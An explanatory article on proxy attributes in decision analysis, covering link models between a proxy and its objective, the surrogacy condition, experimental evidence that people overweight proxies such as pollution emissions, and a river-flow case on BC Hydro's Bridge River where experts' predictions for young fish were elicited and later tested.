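# Modelling the link between a proxy measure and the objective it stands for

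## What a proxy attribute is, and what it means to model its link to the objective

A proxy attribute is a measure that a decision maker uses in place of the thing they care about, because the two are related and the measure is easier to obtain. For example, an environmental regulator measures tonnes of emissions when it wants to prevent illness, an ambulance service measures response times when it wants to keep patients alive, and companies that build AI systems score a coding program on the tests it passes when they want software that works. The term comes from decision analysis, a discipline that helps people choose among options by writing down what they want, what each option might lead to, and how likely each result is. Decision analysts advise people who use a proxy to also model how levels of the proxy translate into levels of the objective. The decision maker then assigns values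 to levels of the objective and uses the model to work out the value of each level of the proxy.

### Objectives and attributes

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) defines an objective as something the decision maker wants to achieve by making the decision. Someone planning a summer vacation may want to see a new part of the country, spend time outdoors and keep costs under control. A fundamental objective is one that the decision maker cares about for its own sake in the decision at hand, so whether a quantity is a proxy depends on what the decision maker wants. For a regulator choosing a pollution rule, less illness is a fundamental objective and tonnes of pollution are a proxy for it. For a plant manager whose only concern is a legal cap on tonnes, the same quantity measures the objective directly.

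An attribute is a scale for measuring how well an option achieves an objective. In *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, Keeney (1976) uses the example of an objective to minimise harm to fish. The attribute might be the number of fish killed, and an option might score 5,000 on it.

Decision analysts distinguish natural, constructed and proxy attributes. A natural attribute is a scale in general use that everyone interprets the same way, such as dollars for cost. A constructed attribute is a scale that the analyst creates for a particular decision. Keeney reproduces one that Kalelkar and colleagues built to compare chemical spills from different modes of transport. It ranges from no effect, through bad smells, spotted leaves and poisonous foliage, to the sterilisation of the whole environment. A proxy attribute measures the objective indirectly, through something related to it.

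Franco and Montibeller (2010), in *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions*, use all of these in a single decision, the choice of a site for a factory in Brazil. They measured logistics costs in dollars. For the supply of skilled labour, they wrote a set of labels ranging from wide availability in the region to a plant that would have to train every new employee. The client also worried about getting planning permission, and for that they used the number of months that processing would take. This is a proxy because an office that processes applications quickly can still refuse them. Proxies tend to come in familiar units such as months, degrees or tonnes, which makes them easy to mistake for natural attributes. To avoid this confusion, Franco and Montibeller classify every attribute twice, by whether its scale is natural or constructed and by whether it measures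 the objective directly.

What makes an attribute a good one? Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, give five desirable properties: an attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Franco and Montibeller spell these out:

- Unambiguous: there is a clear relationship between the impact of an option and the attribute's description of that impact. Numbers usually do better here than words.
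- Comprehensive: the scale covers the full range of possible consequences. Its two ends need care, because badly chosen limits distort the trade-offs that people make along it.
- Direct: the levels describe the consequences themselves, as far as possible.
- Operational: the analyst can get the information in practice, and the decision makers can trade the attribute off against others.
- Understandable: the people deciding grasp the consequences and the trade-offs, and can explain them to others.

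A proxy lacks directness by definition. It is usually chosen because it is operational. An engineer can calculate the temperature of a power station's cooling water from the design, years before anyone could count dead fish. But the lack of directness also weakens some of the other properties, so a proxy can be clear as a measurement and still be hard to use for trade-offs. Everyone on a siting panel understands what 30 degrees is, but nobody on the panel can say what it would be worth, in dollars, to bring the water down to 28 without knowing what two degrees do to the fish.

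### Siting nuclear plants on the New England coast

Keeney's 1976 survey includes a real case from Jacques Gros's doctoral dissertation on where to put 1,000-megawatt nuclear units along the New England coast. *Power Plant Siting* treats this as the problem of a regional agency that has to see the trade-offs among four interest groups: environmentalists, utility companies, regulatory agencies and local groups. With the help of people who knew each group's interests, Gros assessed a utility function (a numerical statement of preferences) for each group. All four functions used the same attributes: monetary cost, population within fifteen miles of the site, temperature of the water released after cooling, and the capacity of the site in 1,000-megawatt units.

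Keeney calls all four of these proxy attributes, though dollars measure cost about as directly as anything can. Population within fifteen miles is the clearest proxy. It presumably matters only because it affects how many people an accident could hurt, which also depends on the wind, the roads out and the design of the reactor. The measure is also crude, because it counts a household one mile away the same as one fourteen miles away and leaves out one at sixteen. Water temperature presumably stands for harm to aquatic life. Keeney says elsewhere in the survey that heated water can disturb local plants and animals, that the damage may spread through the ecological system, and that its size is very hard to estimate.

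In another siting study from the same survey, the consulting firm Woodward-Clyde went further along the causal chain. Its utility function included the impact on fish, waterfowl and endangered species, and the safety of the population from radiation and accidents. Franco and Montibeller recommend the same approach in general. They advise using a direct attribute where one exists, and otherwise trying to split the objective into smaller ones that have direct attributes, without splitting it too far.

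Measuring the objective directly still leaves some difficulties. For salmon and related fish, the consultants found that the number killed was not a good enough attribute, because losing 1,000 fish from a stream of 1,000 is worse than losing 1,000 from a stream of 50,000. The percentage killed was not enough on its own either. For streams with fewer than 100,000 fish, they therefore built a utility function over both the percentage killed and the size of the stock. For larger streams, where no plant was likely to kill half the fish, they used the number killed. These choices depend on hard questions about what people value in a salmon run. A group that assigns utilities to water temperatures has to answer the same questions while also guessing how temperature affects the fish.

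### The link model and the utility it induces

Keeney divides the analysis of a decision into an impact model, which predicts the possible consequences of each option and their probabilities, and a preference model, which is the utility function. An option's expected utility combines the two by multiplying the utility of each possible consequence by its probability and adding the results. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of rational preference, the decision maker should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

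A proxy attribute is used when the impact model stops before it reaches the objective. In Keeney's description of air pollution, the modellers work out how each option changes the sources and amounts of pollution, combine these with weather patterns to get concentrations, and then "perhaps" go on to human health. If they stop at concentrations, the person stating preferences has to infer the effect on illness. Keeney and Howard Raiffa argued in 1976 that such inferences may be too complex for people to make consistently. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) reports this argument and its own experiment, in which people gave the proxy too much weight.

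A link model does that missing piece of prediction explicitly. Write $x$ for a level of the proxy and $y$ for a level of the objective. The link model is the conditional probability distribution

$$p(y \mid x),$$

which states how likely each level of the objective is when the proxy stands at $x$. It may come from data, such as illness records from towns with different pollution levels, or from the judgement of experts. The decision maker assigns utilities $u(y)$ to levels of the objective only. The utility of a proxy level then follows by arithmetic:

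$$u(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, u(y).$$

The proxy $x$ has no utility of its own here. Beliefs about the world enter through $p(y \mid x)$ and values enter through $u(y)$, so a new epidemiological study changes $p(y \mid x)$ but not $u(y)$. This separation also lets two people who disagree about the worth of a tonne of emissions find out whether they disagree about its health effects or about the monetary value of those effects.

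The formula averages the utilities of the possible values of $y$ for a given $x$. Taking the utility of the average $y$ instead generally gives a wrong answer. In an example from Keeney, one option kills half the fish in a stream for certain, and another has an equal chance of killing all of them or none. The expected loss is 50 percent in both cases, but most people would prefer the sure loss, because a stream with half its fish is much closer to an intact stream than to an empty one. Suppose the utilities are 1 for no loss, 0.7 for losing half and 0 for losing everything, and that a water temperature of 26 degrees leads to the sure loss while 28 degrees leads to the gamble. The induced utility is 0.7 at 26 degrees and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 at 28 degrees. Averaging the fish losses first would give 0.7 for both temperatures, wrongly implying that the extra heat is harmless.

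The shortcut is safe when utility is linear in $y$, as it is when every case of illness avoided has the same value. Suppose that a tonne of some pollutant causes 0.2 cases of illness on average, and that a regulator values avoiding each case at $50,000. Avoiding a tonne is then worth 0.2 × $50,000 = $10,000. Now suppose that the regulator skips this calculation and values a tonne directly at $30,000. When a company offers a filter that removes a tonne for $25,000, the regulator accepts and pays $125,000 per case avoided. The $30,000 figure implies $150,000 per case, three times what the regulator believes a case is worth. The regulator can't spot the mistake from that figure alone, because it would be correct for someone who valued a case at $150,000 or believed that a tonne caused 0.6 cases. To see the overpayment, the regulator has to write down both the link and the value of a case.

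The same thing happens with weights, which is how analysts usually handle several objectives at once. In the simplest form that Keeney gives, total utility is a weighted sum,

$$u(c, y) = k_c\, u_c(c) + k_y\, u_y(y),$$

where $c$ is cost, each component utility runs from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, and the $k$'s are the weights. Let cost and illness have equal weights of 0.5. Now replace illness with emissions. Even the cleanest option leaves some illness from other causes, and even the dirtiest does not make everyone ill, so that moving from the highest to the lowest emissions might raise the expected illness utility only from 0.3 to 0.7. The full swing in emissions is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, against 0.5 for the full swing in cost. Someone who reasons that health and money matter equally, and carries the weight of 0.5 over to emissions, gives emissions two and a half times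 the weight that their own values support. The weaker the link, the larger this error.

Building a link model takes effort and introduces errors of its own, so it may not improve on weighting the attributes directly. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* compares the two approaches by simulation. In the link-model approach, the simulated decision maker starts from a given list of attributes, models how they predict performance on each objective, and places preferences on the objectives. This produced less error than weighting the attributes directly, unless there were few attributes and few objectives. A simulation reflects only the errors its designers put into it, so the result supports the general advice to model the link but doesn't show that real people do better by following it.

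### The surrogacy condition

The induced utility $u(x)$ depends on the proxy level and on nothing else. Two actions that lead to the same $x$ therefore get the same utility, whatever else they do. To see what this assumes, write out the expected utility of an action $a$ in full:

$$EU(a) = \sum_x p(x \mid a) \sum_y p(y \mid x, a)\, u(y).$$

The inner sum still contains $a$. It reduces to $u(x)$ for every utility function only if

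$$p(y \mid x, \text{action}) = p(y \mid x).$$

The surrogacy condition holds when, once the proxy level is known, also knowing which action produced it does not help predict the objective. The decision maker can then rank actions by their effect on the proxy, using $u(x)$.

The term "surrogate" comes from medical statistics, where it means a quick measurement that stands in for a slow outcome such as survival. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) recounts that Ross Prentice proposed a condition in 1989 so that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate would also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) writes the condition as an equality that an analyst can check against data. At each level of the surrogate, the outcome must be equally probable with and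 without the treatment.

A strong correlation between proxy and objective is no substitute for modelling the link between them. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) calls the belief that correlation is enough a common misunderstanding, and points out that a treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome even when the two are perfectly correlated. The correlation describes how the two quantities move together in observed cases, and a new action may move one of them by a different route.

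Later versions of the condition are less strict. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026) requires only that the treatment add no predictive information once the surrogate and a set of baseline characteristics are known. In the pollution example, a tonne released in a crowded city presumably causes more illness than a tonne released in a desert. If one rule cuts emissions in cities and another cuts them in deserts, tonnage alone fails the condition, but tonnage and location together may meet it. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) relaxes the condition in a different way, requiring only that the average outcome at each surrogate level be the same across treatments. That is enough for the $50,000 cases of illness, where the value depends only on the average, but not for the fish.

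*On the role of surrogates* shows that the condition can fail even when the action works entirely through the proxy, if something unmeasured influences both the proxy and the objective. For example, cooling towers lower the temperature of the water that a plant releases. Suppose they affect fish in no other way, while drought both warms a river and harms its fish in other ways. Two rivers both measure 26 degrees, but only one has a tower. That river would be warmer without the tower, so it is more likely to be in drought, and its fish are probably worse off. Knowing about the tower therefore changes the forecast even though the tower did the fish no harm, and a link model that uses temperature alone will misjudge what towers achieve. Adding a measurement of drought would correct the model.

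The condition also concerns whole populations. *Novel Criteria* reports Frangakis and Rubin's objection that it can hold even when a treatment changes the outcome for particular people without changing their surrogate. This may be more tolerable for a regulator who adds up cases across a country than for a doctor treating one patient.

Finally, the evidence for a link usually comes from outside the decision at hand. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* includes a simulated case in which surrogacy holds within the experiment but the estimates are still biased, because the method takes the relation between surrogate and outcome from historical data and that relation has since changed. A link can also change outside its observed range (the proxy levels, actions and circumstances that the evidence covers), so that a slope measured at moderate levels misleads at extreme ones. The action can have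 a direct effect on the objective, one that bypasses the proxy, as when certain heart-rhythm drugs suppressed irregular beats but increased deaths. A decision maker who picks the option with the highest proxy score also tends to pick one whose score contains a large error in its favour, so the objective turns out worse than the score suggested.

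## Pollution emissions and illness: an experiment on weighing a proxy directly

Keeney and Raiffa argued against valuing proxies directly in 1976 because they suspected that the difficulty of doing so would bias people's answers to an analyst's questions. Suppose an analyst asks a regulator how much it would be worth spending to cut a region's emissions from 10,000 tonnes a year to 2,000. To answer well, the regulator has to think of the numbers of illnesses that might follow at 10,000 tonnes, judge how likely each number is, decide how bad each would be, and average the results. The regulator then has to do the same for 2,000 tonnes and compare the difference with a sum of money. This is the induced-utility calculation done in the regulator's head, and an analyst who wants a full utility function will ask many such questions.

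### Two sets of answers from the same people

Fischer and colleagues tested this with choices about pollution control. Each participant gave two sets of utility assessments. In one set, every outcome combined a cost of pollution control with a level of pollution-related illness. In the other, every outcome combined a cost with a level of emissions, an indirect measure of illness. Because cost appears in both sets, the researchers could compare how much money a participant would give up for less illness with how much they would give up for lower emissions.

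Given a link between emissions and illness, the answers about illness determine what the answers about emissions should be. The weight on emissions should equal the weight on illness multiplied by the rise in expected illness utility that controlling emissions can achieve, as in the earlier example where a weight of 0.5 shrank to 0.2.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose cost ranges from zero to $100 million, illness ranges from zero to 1,000 cases, and the regulator values each case avoided at $100,000. Preventing all 1,000 cases is then worth $100 million, the same as the full range of cost, so cost and illness have equal weights. Suppose also that emissions and illness are linked as follows.

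| Emissions | 60% chance | 30% chance | 10% chance | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tonnes | 200 cases | 400 cases | 1,000 cases | 340 |
| 2,000 tonnes | 50 cases | 100 cases | 300 cases | 90 |

The cut in emissions prevents 250 cases of illness on average and is worth $25 million. The expected utilities of illness, 0.66 and 0.91, differ by 0.25, so emissions should get a quarter of the weight that illness gets.

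Nearly all the participants gave emissions much more weight than expected utility theory prescribed. Fischer and colleagues also simulated a policy decision and found that the excess weight led to a substantial loss of expected utility. This result matters because a wrong weight doesn't always lead to a wrong choice. Suppose the regulator in the example values the cut at $100 million instead of $25 million. New equipment would achieve it for $55 million, while a set of filters would cut emissions only to 6,000 tonnes, prevent half as many cases, and cost $10 million. The regulator buys the equipment, which is worth $30 million less than it costs, and rejects the filters, which are worth $2.5 million more than they cost. If the equipment cost only $20 million, however, it would be the best choice at either valuation and the mistake would do no harm. The loss therefore depends on which options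 are available as well as on the size of the bias.

The finding rests on a comparison between two sets of judgements, so someone could object that the answers about emissions were the sensible ones. People might dislike emissions for reasons other than illness, such as dirty air or damage to forests. A participant who considered those harms would rightly give emissions extra weight, and the experimenters would count it as bias. They presented emissions as a measure of illness, which makes this explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out. In a real decision, the remedy would be to add forest damage as a separate objective with its own link to emissions.

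A cleaner way to separate people's values from their mistakes in expressing them is to assign the values in advance. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, trained people to evaluate outcomes by someone else's known values, then examined how well they expressed those values through choosing, rating and matching. This design lets the experimenter treat a discrepancy as an error. If the instructions had specified that only illness and money counted, nobody could defend a participant's extra weight on emissions as a private concern for trees. However, Huber and colleagues were comparing ways of expressing preferences and did not study proxies.

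### Three shortcuts

To explain the bias, Fischer and colleagues built three models of the shortcuts people might take when they value a proxy. In the best guess model, a person considers only the most likely level of illness at each emissions level. In the worst case model, the person considers only the worst level. In the relative importance model, the person takes a general attitude about how much one objective matters compared with another, such as "health matters as much as money", and turns it into a weight without working out how much money they would trade for a tonne of emissions.

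For the regulator above, these shortcuts give very different values for the same cut in emissions:

| Method | Cases assumed at 10,000 tonnes | Cases assumed at 2,000 tonnes | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 340 | 90 | $25 million |
| Best guess | 200 | 50 | $15 million |
| Worst case | 1,000 | 300 | $70 million |
| Relative importance | not considered | not considered | $100 million |

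Here the best guess rule undervalues the cut, because it ignores the small chance of a very bad year, which is more harmful at high emissions. The same rule would give the right answer if the distribution were symmetrical and the value per case constant, so it doesn't easily explain why nearly everyone gives emissions too much weight. The worst case rule overvalues the cut in this example, but it would give the cut no value if 1,000 cases were the worst possibility at both emissions levels. Someone who relies on relative importance gives emissions the full weight of illness regardless of the link, and so overweights emissions whenever the link is imperfect.

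The results strongly favoured the relative importance model. According to this model, when people set the weights, they hear "emissions", think of health, and report how much they care about health. They don't try to infer how emissions affect health, whereas Keeney and Raiffa feared that they would attempt this difficult inference and do it badly. If the model is right, giving people better information about the link, or more time to think about it, would not help much unless it also changed the way they answered.

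People tend to divide weight too evenly among objectives, which decision analysts call the equalising bias, and this could also explain the overweighting of emissions. A participant who gave about half the weight to illness in one set of questions and about half to emissions in the other would overweight emissions, even without considering how important health is. If people rely on relative importance, those who put an unusually high weight on illness should also put an unusually high weight on emissions, whereas if they merely split the weight evenly, their weights on illness should predict little about their weights on emissions.

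Later work on weights fits the idea that people report general importance. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments on the principle that an attribute should get more weight when its outcomes span a greater range. This principle applies to all attributes, including proxies. If the cheapest and most expensive options differ by $100, cost should barely count in the decision, however much the decision maker cares about money in general. Decision analysts call ignoring this principle "range insensitivity".

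Overweighting a proxy looks like a hidden form of range insensitivity. Illness could run from zero to 1,000 cases, but emissions control can move the expected number only from 340 to 90. Someone who gives emissions the full weight of illness acts as if emissions control could cover the whole range. This error is harder to notice than ordinary range insensitivity because the emissions range is presented in tonnes rather than in the cases that matter.

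### Avoiding the proxy or modelling the link

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, reviewed the errors that affect the judgements analysts collect from experts and decision makers. They use the term "proxy bias" for the tendency to give proxies more weight than the fundamental objectives they stand for. The only evidence they cite for it is the 1987 experiment, which tested one pair of attributes. They illustrate the temptation to use proxies with a power plant, whose annual pollutant emissions are often easier to measure than the resulting health effects.

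Montibeller and von Winterfeldt sort biases by how easily an analyst can correct them. People who neglect base rates (how common something is in general) usually accept the logic once someone explains it, and an analyst can avoid the problem by asking about the base rate separately. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider proxy bias difficult to correct. They attribute it to a faulty mapping between what people see and how they respond, rather than to a poor strategy that people would give up once they saw the mistake. On this view, warning a regulator that people overweight emissions would do little good, since the regulator could not tell how far to adjust.

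Both of their remedies therefore remove the judgement instead of trying to improve it. The analyst can avoid proxy attributes and measure the fundamental objective on a natural or constructed scale, as Keeney and Gregory recommend. Or the analyst can build a model that relates the proxy to the fundamental objective and ask the decision maker to weight only the objective.

Replacing the proxy with a verbal scale can introduce another bias. *Does counting change what counts* (Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with over 23,000 participants, on decisions that included hiring, donations and policy. People tended to favour the option that was better on whichever dimension was given in numbers. Chang and colleagues attribute this to a feeling that numbers are easier to compare, and found the effect more often in people who are comfortable with numbers. An analyst who replaces tonnes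 with descriptions such as "moderate respiratory illness in the region", and leaves cost in dollars, may therefore stop people overweighting emissions but lead them to underweight health. A link model that estimates the number of cases avoids this problem.

It would also be a mistake to ask the decision maker to weight both the tonnes and the cases. *Translated Attributes as Choice Architecture* distinguishes two ways re-expressing a physical attribute can change a decision. The new expression can remind people of an objective and direct them towards achieving it, which is what the analyst wants. But people also use simple rules, such as counting the attributes on which an option wins, and a low-emission option would then get credit twice for the same benefit. If illness is the only reason to care about emissions, the cases should replace the tonnes.

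Weighting the objectives instead of the proxies doesn't remove the other difficulties of weighting. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt advise against asking people to distribute 100 points according to importance, which seems to encourage the relative importance shortcut. They report that most analysts use swing weights, which compare the value of moving each attribute from its worst level to its best, and check some of the weights against explicit trade-offs. Even with these methods, people may not adjust their weights enough for the range. Swing weighting also can't be relied on to correct proxy bias. The regulator would be reminded that emissions range from 10,000 tonnes to 2,000, but would still have to work out how that change affects illness.

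### The errors that a link model adds

A sceptic could accept all of this and still prefer to weight emissions directly, because a link model also consists of judgements or estimates, each of which may be wrong. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt note that experts who state probabilities tend to give ranges that are too narrow, overestimate the chance of events that come easily to mind, and stay too close to the first number they consider. Analysts of environmental risk often deliberately choose "conservative" models, which overstate harm to be safe.

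If the experts' range for illness is too narrow but its average is right, a regulator who values every case equally loses nothing, because only the average enters the calculation. A deliberately cautious estimate does more damage. If the modellers double the expected number of cases at both emissions levels, the value of the cut rises from $25 million to $50 million, and the regulator overpays for emissions control, much as someone with proxy bias would. But another expert can find the doubling in the model and dispute it. It would be clearer for a cautious regulator to express that caution in the value placed on illness and keep the prediction as accurate as possible.

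Butler, Dyer and Jia, in *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models*, examined whether the extra step of modelling the link between attributes and objectives is worthwhile for people who receive a list of attributes and never get the chance to think about their objectives. A car buyer, for example, may see engine power, weight and fuel consumption, but care about safety, running costs and enjoyment. Extra weight can protect the people inside a car but also raises the fuel bill, so a buyer who gives weight a single importance score has to balance the two effects in that score.

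Simulation is useful here because a real person's true weights can't be observed. For example, *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* compares the quality of decisions based on equal weights, weights from rankings and weights from ratio judgements, when the judgements are unbiased but contain random error. Butler and colleagues also used simulation to compare direct weighting with the two-step approach of modelling the link and then weighting the objectives. The two-step approach did better except in small problems.

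A simple calculation suggests one reason for this pattern, though real judgements are messier. Suppose that every judgement has a random error of about 20 percent. If an attribute serves a single objective, the two-step weight is the product of two judgements, the weight of the objective and the strength of the link. Their errors combine to about 28 percent ($\sqrt{2} \times 20$), which is worse than the 20 percent from judging the attribute's weight directly. If the attribute instead contributes equally to $m$ objectives, all in the same direction, the two-step weight is a sum of $m$ products. Their independent errors partly cancel, which leaves about $28/\sqrt{m}$ percent. The two methods are equally accurate at two objectives, and at four the two-step error falls to 14 percent. This assumes that direct judgement stays just as accurate as the number of objectives grows. If it gets worse,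 as Keeney and Raiffa's argument implies, the two-step approach has a larger advantage.

The exception for small problems may not apply to the pollution experiment, even though it had only two attributes and two objectives. The calculation above assumes that direct judgements are right on average, so the extra step only adds noise. But participants in the 1987 experiment erred almost uniformly in one direction. If the regulator's direct judgement overstates the value of the cut fourfold, as it does under relative importance, then a two-step estimate with a 28 percent error is far better, even with one proxy and one objective. The number of attributes is therefore a poor guide by itself, and an analyst also has to ask whether the decision maker is likely to substitute a general feeling about health for a judgement about tonnes.

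Neither study tests the effect of an optimiser, meaning a person, company or algorithm that searches for whatever scores best on the proxy. Fischer and colleagues asked people to value given levels of cost, illness and emissions, and Butler and colleagues simulated errors in stating preferences. Nobody in either study gained by lowering the emissions figure without preventing illness. A company paid for each tonne it removes might run its filters only while inspectors are measuring, or clean up a remote plant and leave the one in the city alone. The measured level could then fall to 2,000 tonnes while expected illness stayed well above 90 cases. A regulator with the right weights would offer less for each tonne than one with proxy bias, which would make such tricks less profitable, but it would still pay for 250 avoided cases that the company had not delivered.

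## River flow and fish: a link elicited from experts and then tested

Analysts often have no data from which to estimate the link they want to model. BC Hydro, British Columbia's electricity utility, had this problem on the Bridge River, where it had to agree with regulators and other interested parties on how much water to release below a dam. All of them cared about salmon and trout, but nobody knew how the fish would respond to more water. Two biologists therefore stated their beliefs as probabilities. Researchers went on counting young fish for two decades while BC Hydro varied the flow, which gave the elicited link an unusually thorough check.

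### From flow to habitat to fish

The Bridge River once carried an average of 100 cubic metres of water per second (m³/s). A hydroelectric project completed in 1960 diverted the water at Terzaghi Dam to power stations in a neighbouring watershed. According to Triton Environmental Consultants' *Bridge River Instream Flow Study* (1996), the first four kilometres below the dam then ran dry most of the time. Farther down, groundwater and small tributaries supplied about 1 percent of the old flow. After eight years of litigation and research, BC Hydro agreed to release an annual average of 3 m³/s, which it could otherwise have used to generate electricity.

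Flow is a convenient proxy for fish because the operator controls it with a gate, and channel surveys show how much riverbed a given flow covers. But young fish need water of a suitable depth and speed, so biologists often use a second proxy, the area of usable habitat. The standard tool for calculating it is the Physical Habitat Simulation System, or PHABSIM, which a team sponsored by the US Fish and Wildlife Service developed in the 1970s.

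The analyst divides a stretch of river into cells, typically about 20 across the channel, and uses a hydraulic model to estimate the depth and speed of the water in each cell at each flow. Preference curves, based on where biologists find fish, then give the depth, the speed and the type of riverbed a score between 0 and 1. In the usual version, the analyst multiplies the area of each cell by its three scores and adds up the results:

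$$WUA(Q) = \sum_i A_i \, f(d_i)\, g(v_i)\, h(s_i),$$

where $Q$ is the flow, $A_i$ is the area of cell $i$, and $d_i$, $v_i$ and $s_i$ are its depth, speed and riverbed. The total is called the weighted usable area. For example, a cell of 10 square metres with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 1 contributes 4 square metres. If a higher flow improves the depth score to 0.9 but cuts the speed score to 0.2, the same cell contributes only 1.8. Usable area can therefore shrink while the river gets wider.

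On the Bridge River, usable area peaked at a release of 1 m³/s. But the standard methods explained only about half the variation in fish density at low flow, so the biologists had little confidence that they could predict fish numbers at higher flows.

### Asking two experts for the link

In *Using Expert Judgment and Stakeholder Values to Evaluate Adaptive Management Options*, Failing, Horn and Higgins (2004) describe how they obtained the link from a senior scientist at the federal fisheries department and a senior biologist at BC Hydro. The two represented organisations that had disagreed about the release, but had worked closely together and understood the river in a similar way.

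At a first meeting, the experts agreed to predict the total weight, or biomass, of young salmon and trout in the river each autumn. They also agreed to base their predictions on the relation between flow and wetted area, the habitat simulations, the biomass measured before any release, and a summary of fish densities in other British Columbia streams. Finally, they defined two competing hypotheses.

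- High Good: the number of young fish is proportional to wetted area, and releasing more water doesn't reduce the quality of the habitat.
- Low Good: more water widens the river but makes it faster and cloudier and changes its temperature, so that each square metre supports fewer fish. In the most pessimistic version, any release reduces the total.

Each expert then worked alone, considering releases of 1, 3, 6 and 9 m³/s under each hypothesis. Failing and colleagues first asked for a best guess of biomass, one equally likely to be too high or too low. The experts had little confidence in these guesses, and they had been reluctant to give probability distributions because they thought these would look falsely precise. They were more comfortable once they could add low and high values and say they were 90 percent confident that the truth lay between them. Afterwards they reviewed each other's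 approach and could revise their answers.

One expert started from a measured biomass of about 640 kg with no release. Under High Good, this expert expected biomass to keep rising with flow, but saw less than a 5 percent chance that it would exceed about 1,700 kg at 9 m³/s. The expert reasoned that cold, cloudy water and the canyon would limit the fish at any flow. Under Low Good, the expert expected biomass to peak at 1 m³/s and then fall. The other expert's answers followed the same pattern with higher peaks. These limits alone were informative, because some of the people involved had been imagining tenfold increases.

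The experts also stated how probable they thought each hypothesis was. With $x$ for the release, $y$ for biomass, and $H$ and $L$ for High Good and Low Good, the link model is

$$p(y \mid x) = P(H)\,p(y \mid x, H) + P(L)\,p(y \mid x, L).$$

Asking instead for one wide range of biomass at each flow would have hidden that much of the uncertainty at every flow came from the same question, which an experiment might answer.

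Failing and colleagues combined the two experts' answers in a simulation that drew repeatedly from both, giving each expert equal weight. Because averaging can hide disagreement, the charts for the committee showed both the combined 90 percent range and the most extreme values either expert had given. For a fixed release of 1 m³/s, the combined range ran from about 500 to 1,200 kg and the extremes from about 400 to 1,500 kg. The experts differed little from each other, and most of the uncertainty came from differences between the hypotheses. Failing and colleagues acknowledge that using two experts with such similar views may have understated the uncertainty, and would have preferred three to five.

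### Choosing which flows to try

The committee could choose one release permanently, or try several and keep the best. To compare these options, the experts estimated how likely a trial was to point to the correct hypothesis. An invented example shows why this estimate matters. Suppose Low Good has a probability of 60 percent and biomass would be as follows.

| Release | If Low Good is true | If High Good is true | Expected biomass |
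|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m³/s | 1,000 kg | 800 kg | 920 kg |
| 6 m³/s | 500 kg | 1,300 kg | 820 kg |

Without a trial, the best choice is a release of 1 m³/s, with an expected biomass of 920 kg. A trial that always identified the true hypothesis would raise this to 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 1,300 = 1,120 kg. If the trial is right only 80 percent of the time, the committee will sometimes choose the wrong release, and the expected biomass rises by only half as much, to 1,020 kg.

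Some participants were surprised that the expected gain from the real trials was so small. Failing and colleagues think these participants had been imagining a perfect experiment. Fish are hard to sample in fast, cloudy water, so a trial of a high flow was especially likely to give misleading results.

Among the permanent releases, 1 m³/s had the highest expected biomass, the narrowest range and the lowest cost. The trials had a slightly higher expected biomass and a higher 90 percent range, 800 to 1,400 kg, because the committee could drop a flow that did badly. Everyone on the committee supported the trials, with two changes. In the original design, a good result at 6 m³/s would have led to a trial at 9, without a test of 1. The analysis showed that 1 m³/s might produce plenty of fish cheaply, so the committee guaranteed a trial at that flow. It also postponed the 9 m³/s trial because of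 the cost, the uncertain benefit and the possible harm to wildlife and riverside plants. These changes cut the programme's expected cost from $4.9 million to $3.5 million. Before the elicitation, regulators had rejected any test below 3 m³/s and insisted on 9 or more.

Failing and colleagues considered a utility function too unwieldy and opaque for such a mixed group, so instead of following the textbook procedure of assigning utilities to the objective, they presented kilograms of fish beside dollars and let people weigh them. When they had earlier asked how much extra biomass would justify the cost of more water, the answers implied values between $90 and $35,000 per kilogram. Faced with an actual choice, the same people unanimously rejected the 9 m³/s release, which would have cost about $1,400 per kilogram. Because the link had been modelled, they did not have to value cubic metres of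 water, but a kilogram of young fish was also hard to value in the abstract.

Biomass was itself a proxy for the wider health of the river, and nobody modelled that second link. But the committee planned to monitor wildlife and the river's appearance during the trials, and to consider both when choosing a permanent flow.

### What happened to the fish

The first release, averaging 3 m³/s, began in August 2000. In *Test of an environmental flow release in a British Columbia river*, Bradford, Higgins and colleagues (2011) compared the number of young fish before and after it, using data from 1996 to 2008. The total rose, but most of the gain came from the previously dry channel just below the dam, which fish colonised quickly. In *Bridge River Aquatic Monitoring Program*, Sneep and Higgens (2004) reported that by 2003 this channel had the highest average biomass estimate of the three stretches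 they compared. Where water had already been running, some species increased and others declined, and the total changed little.

This result fits neither simple prediction. The habitat simulations implied that more water would make the existing river worse for fish, while the "more flow, more fish" view implied that it would improve it. The gain in the dry channel is easy to attribute to the release, because fish can't live there without water. The lack of change elsewhere is harder to interpret, because a comparison over time could miss a modest benefit if other conditions worsened in the same years.

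Bradford, Korman and Sneep (2022), in *Adaptive Management of Flows in a Regulated River*, extended the record to 26 years. BC Hydro doubled the average release to 6 m³/s in 2011. Then, in 2016, problems with its reservoirs and generating equipment forced it to release far more water for three years. The researchers kept counting fish through this period, although nobody had planned it as a trial.

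| Years | Release | Young salmon and trout |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | None | Almost none in the dry channel, many farther down |
| 2000–2010 | 3 m³/s | Higher total, mostly because of the rewetted channel |
| 2011–2015 | 6 m³/s | Numbers still high for most species |
| 2016–2018 | Summer flows about four times those of 2011–2015 | Large declines in rainbow trout and coho salmon |
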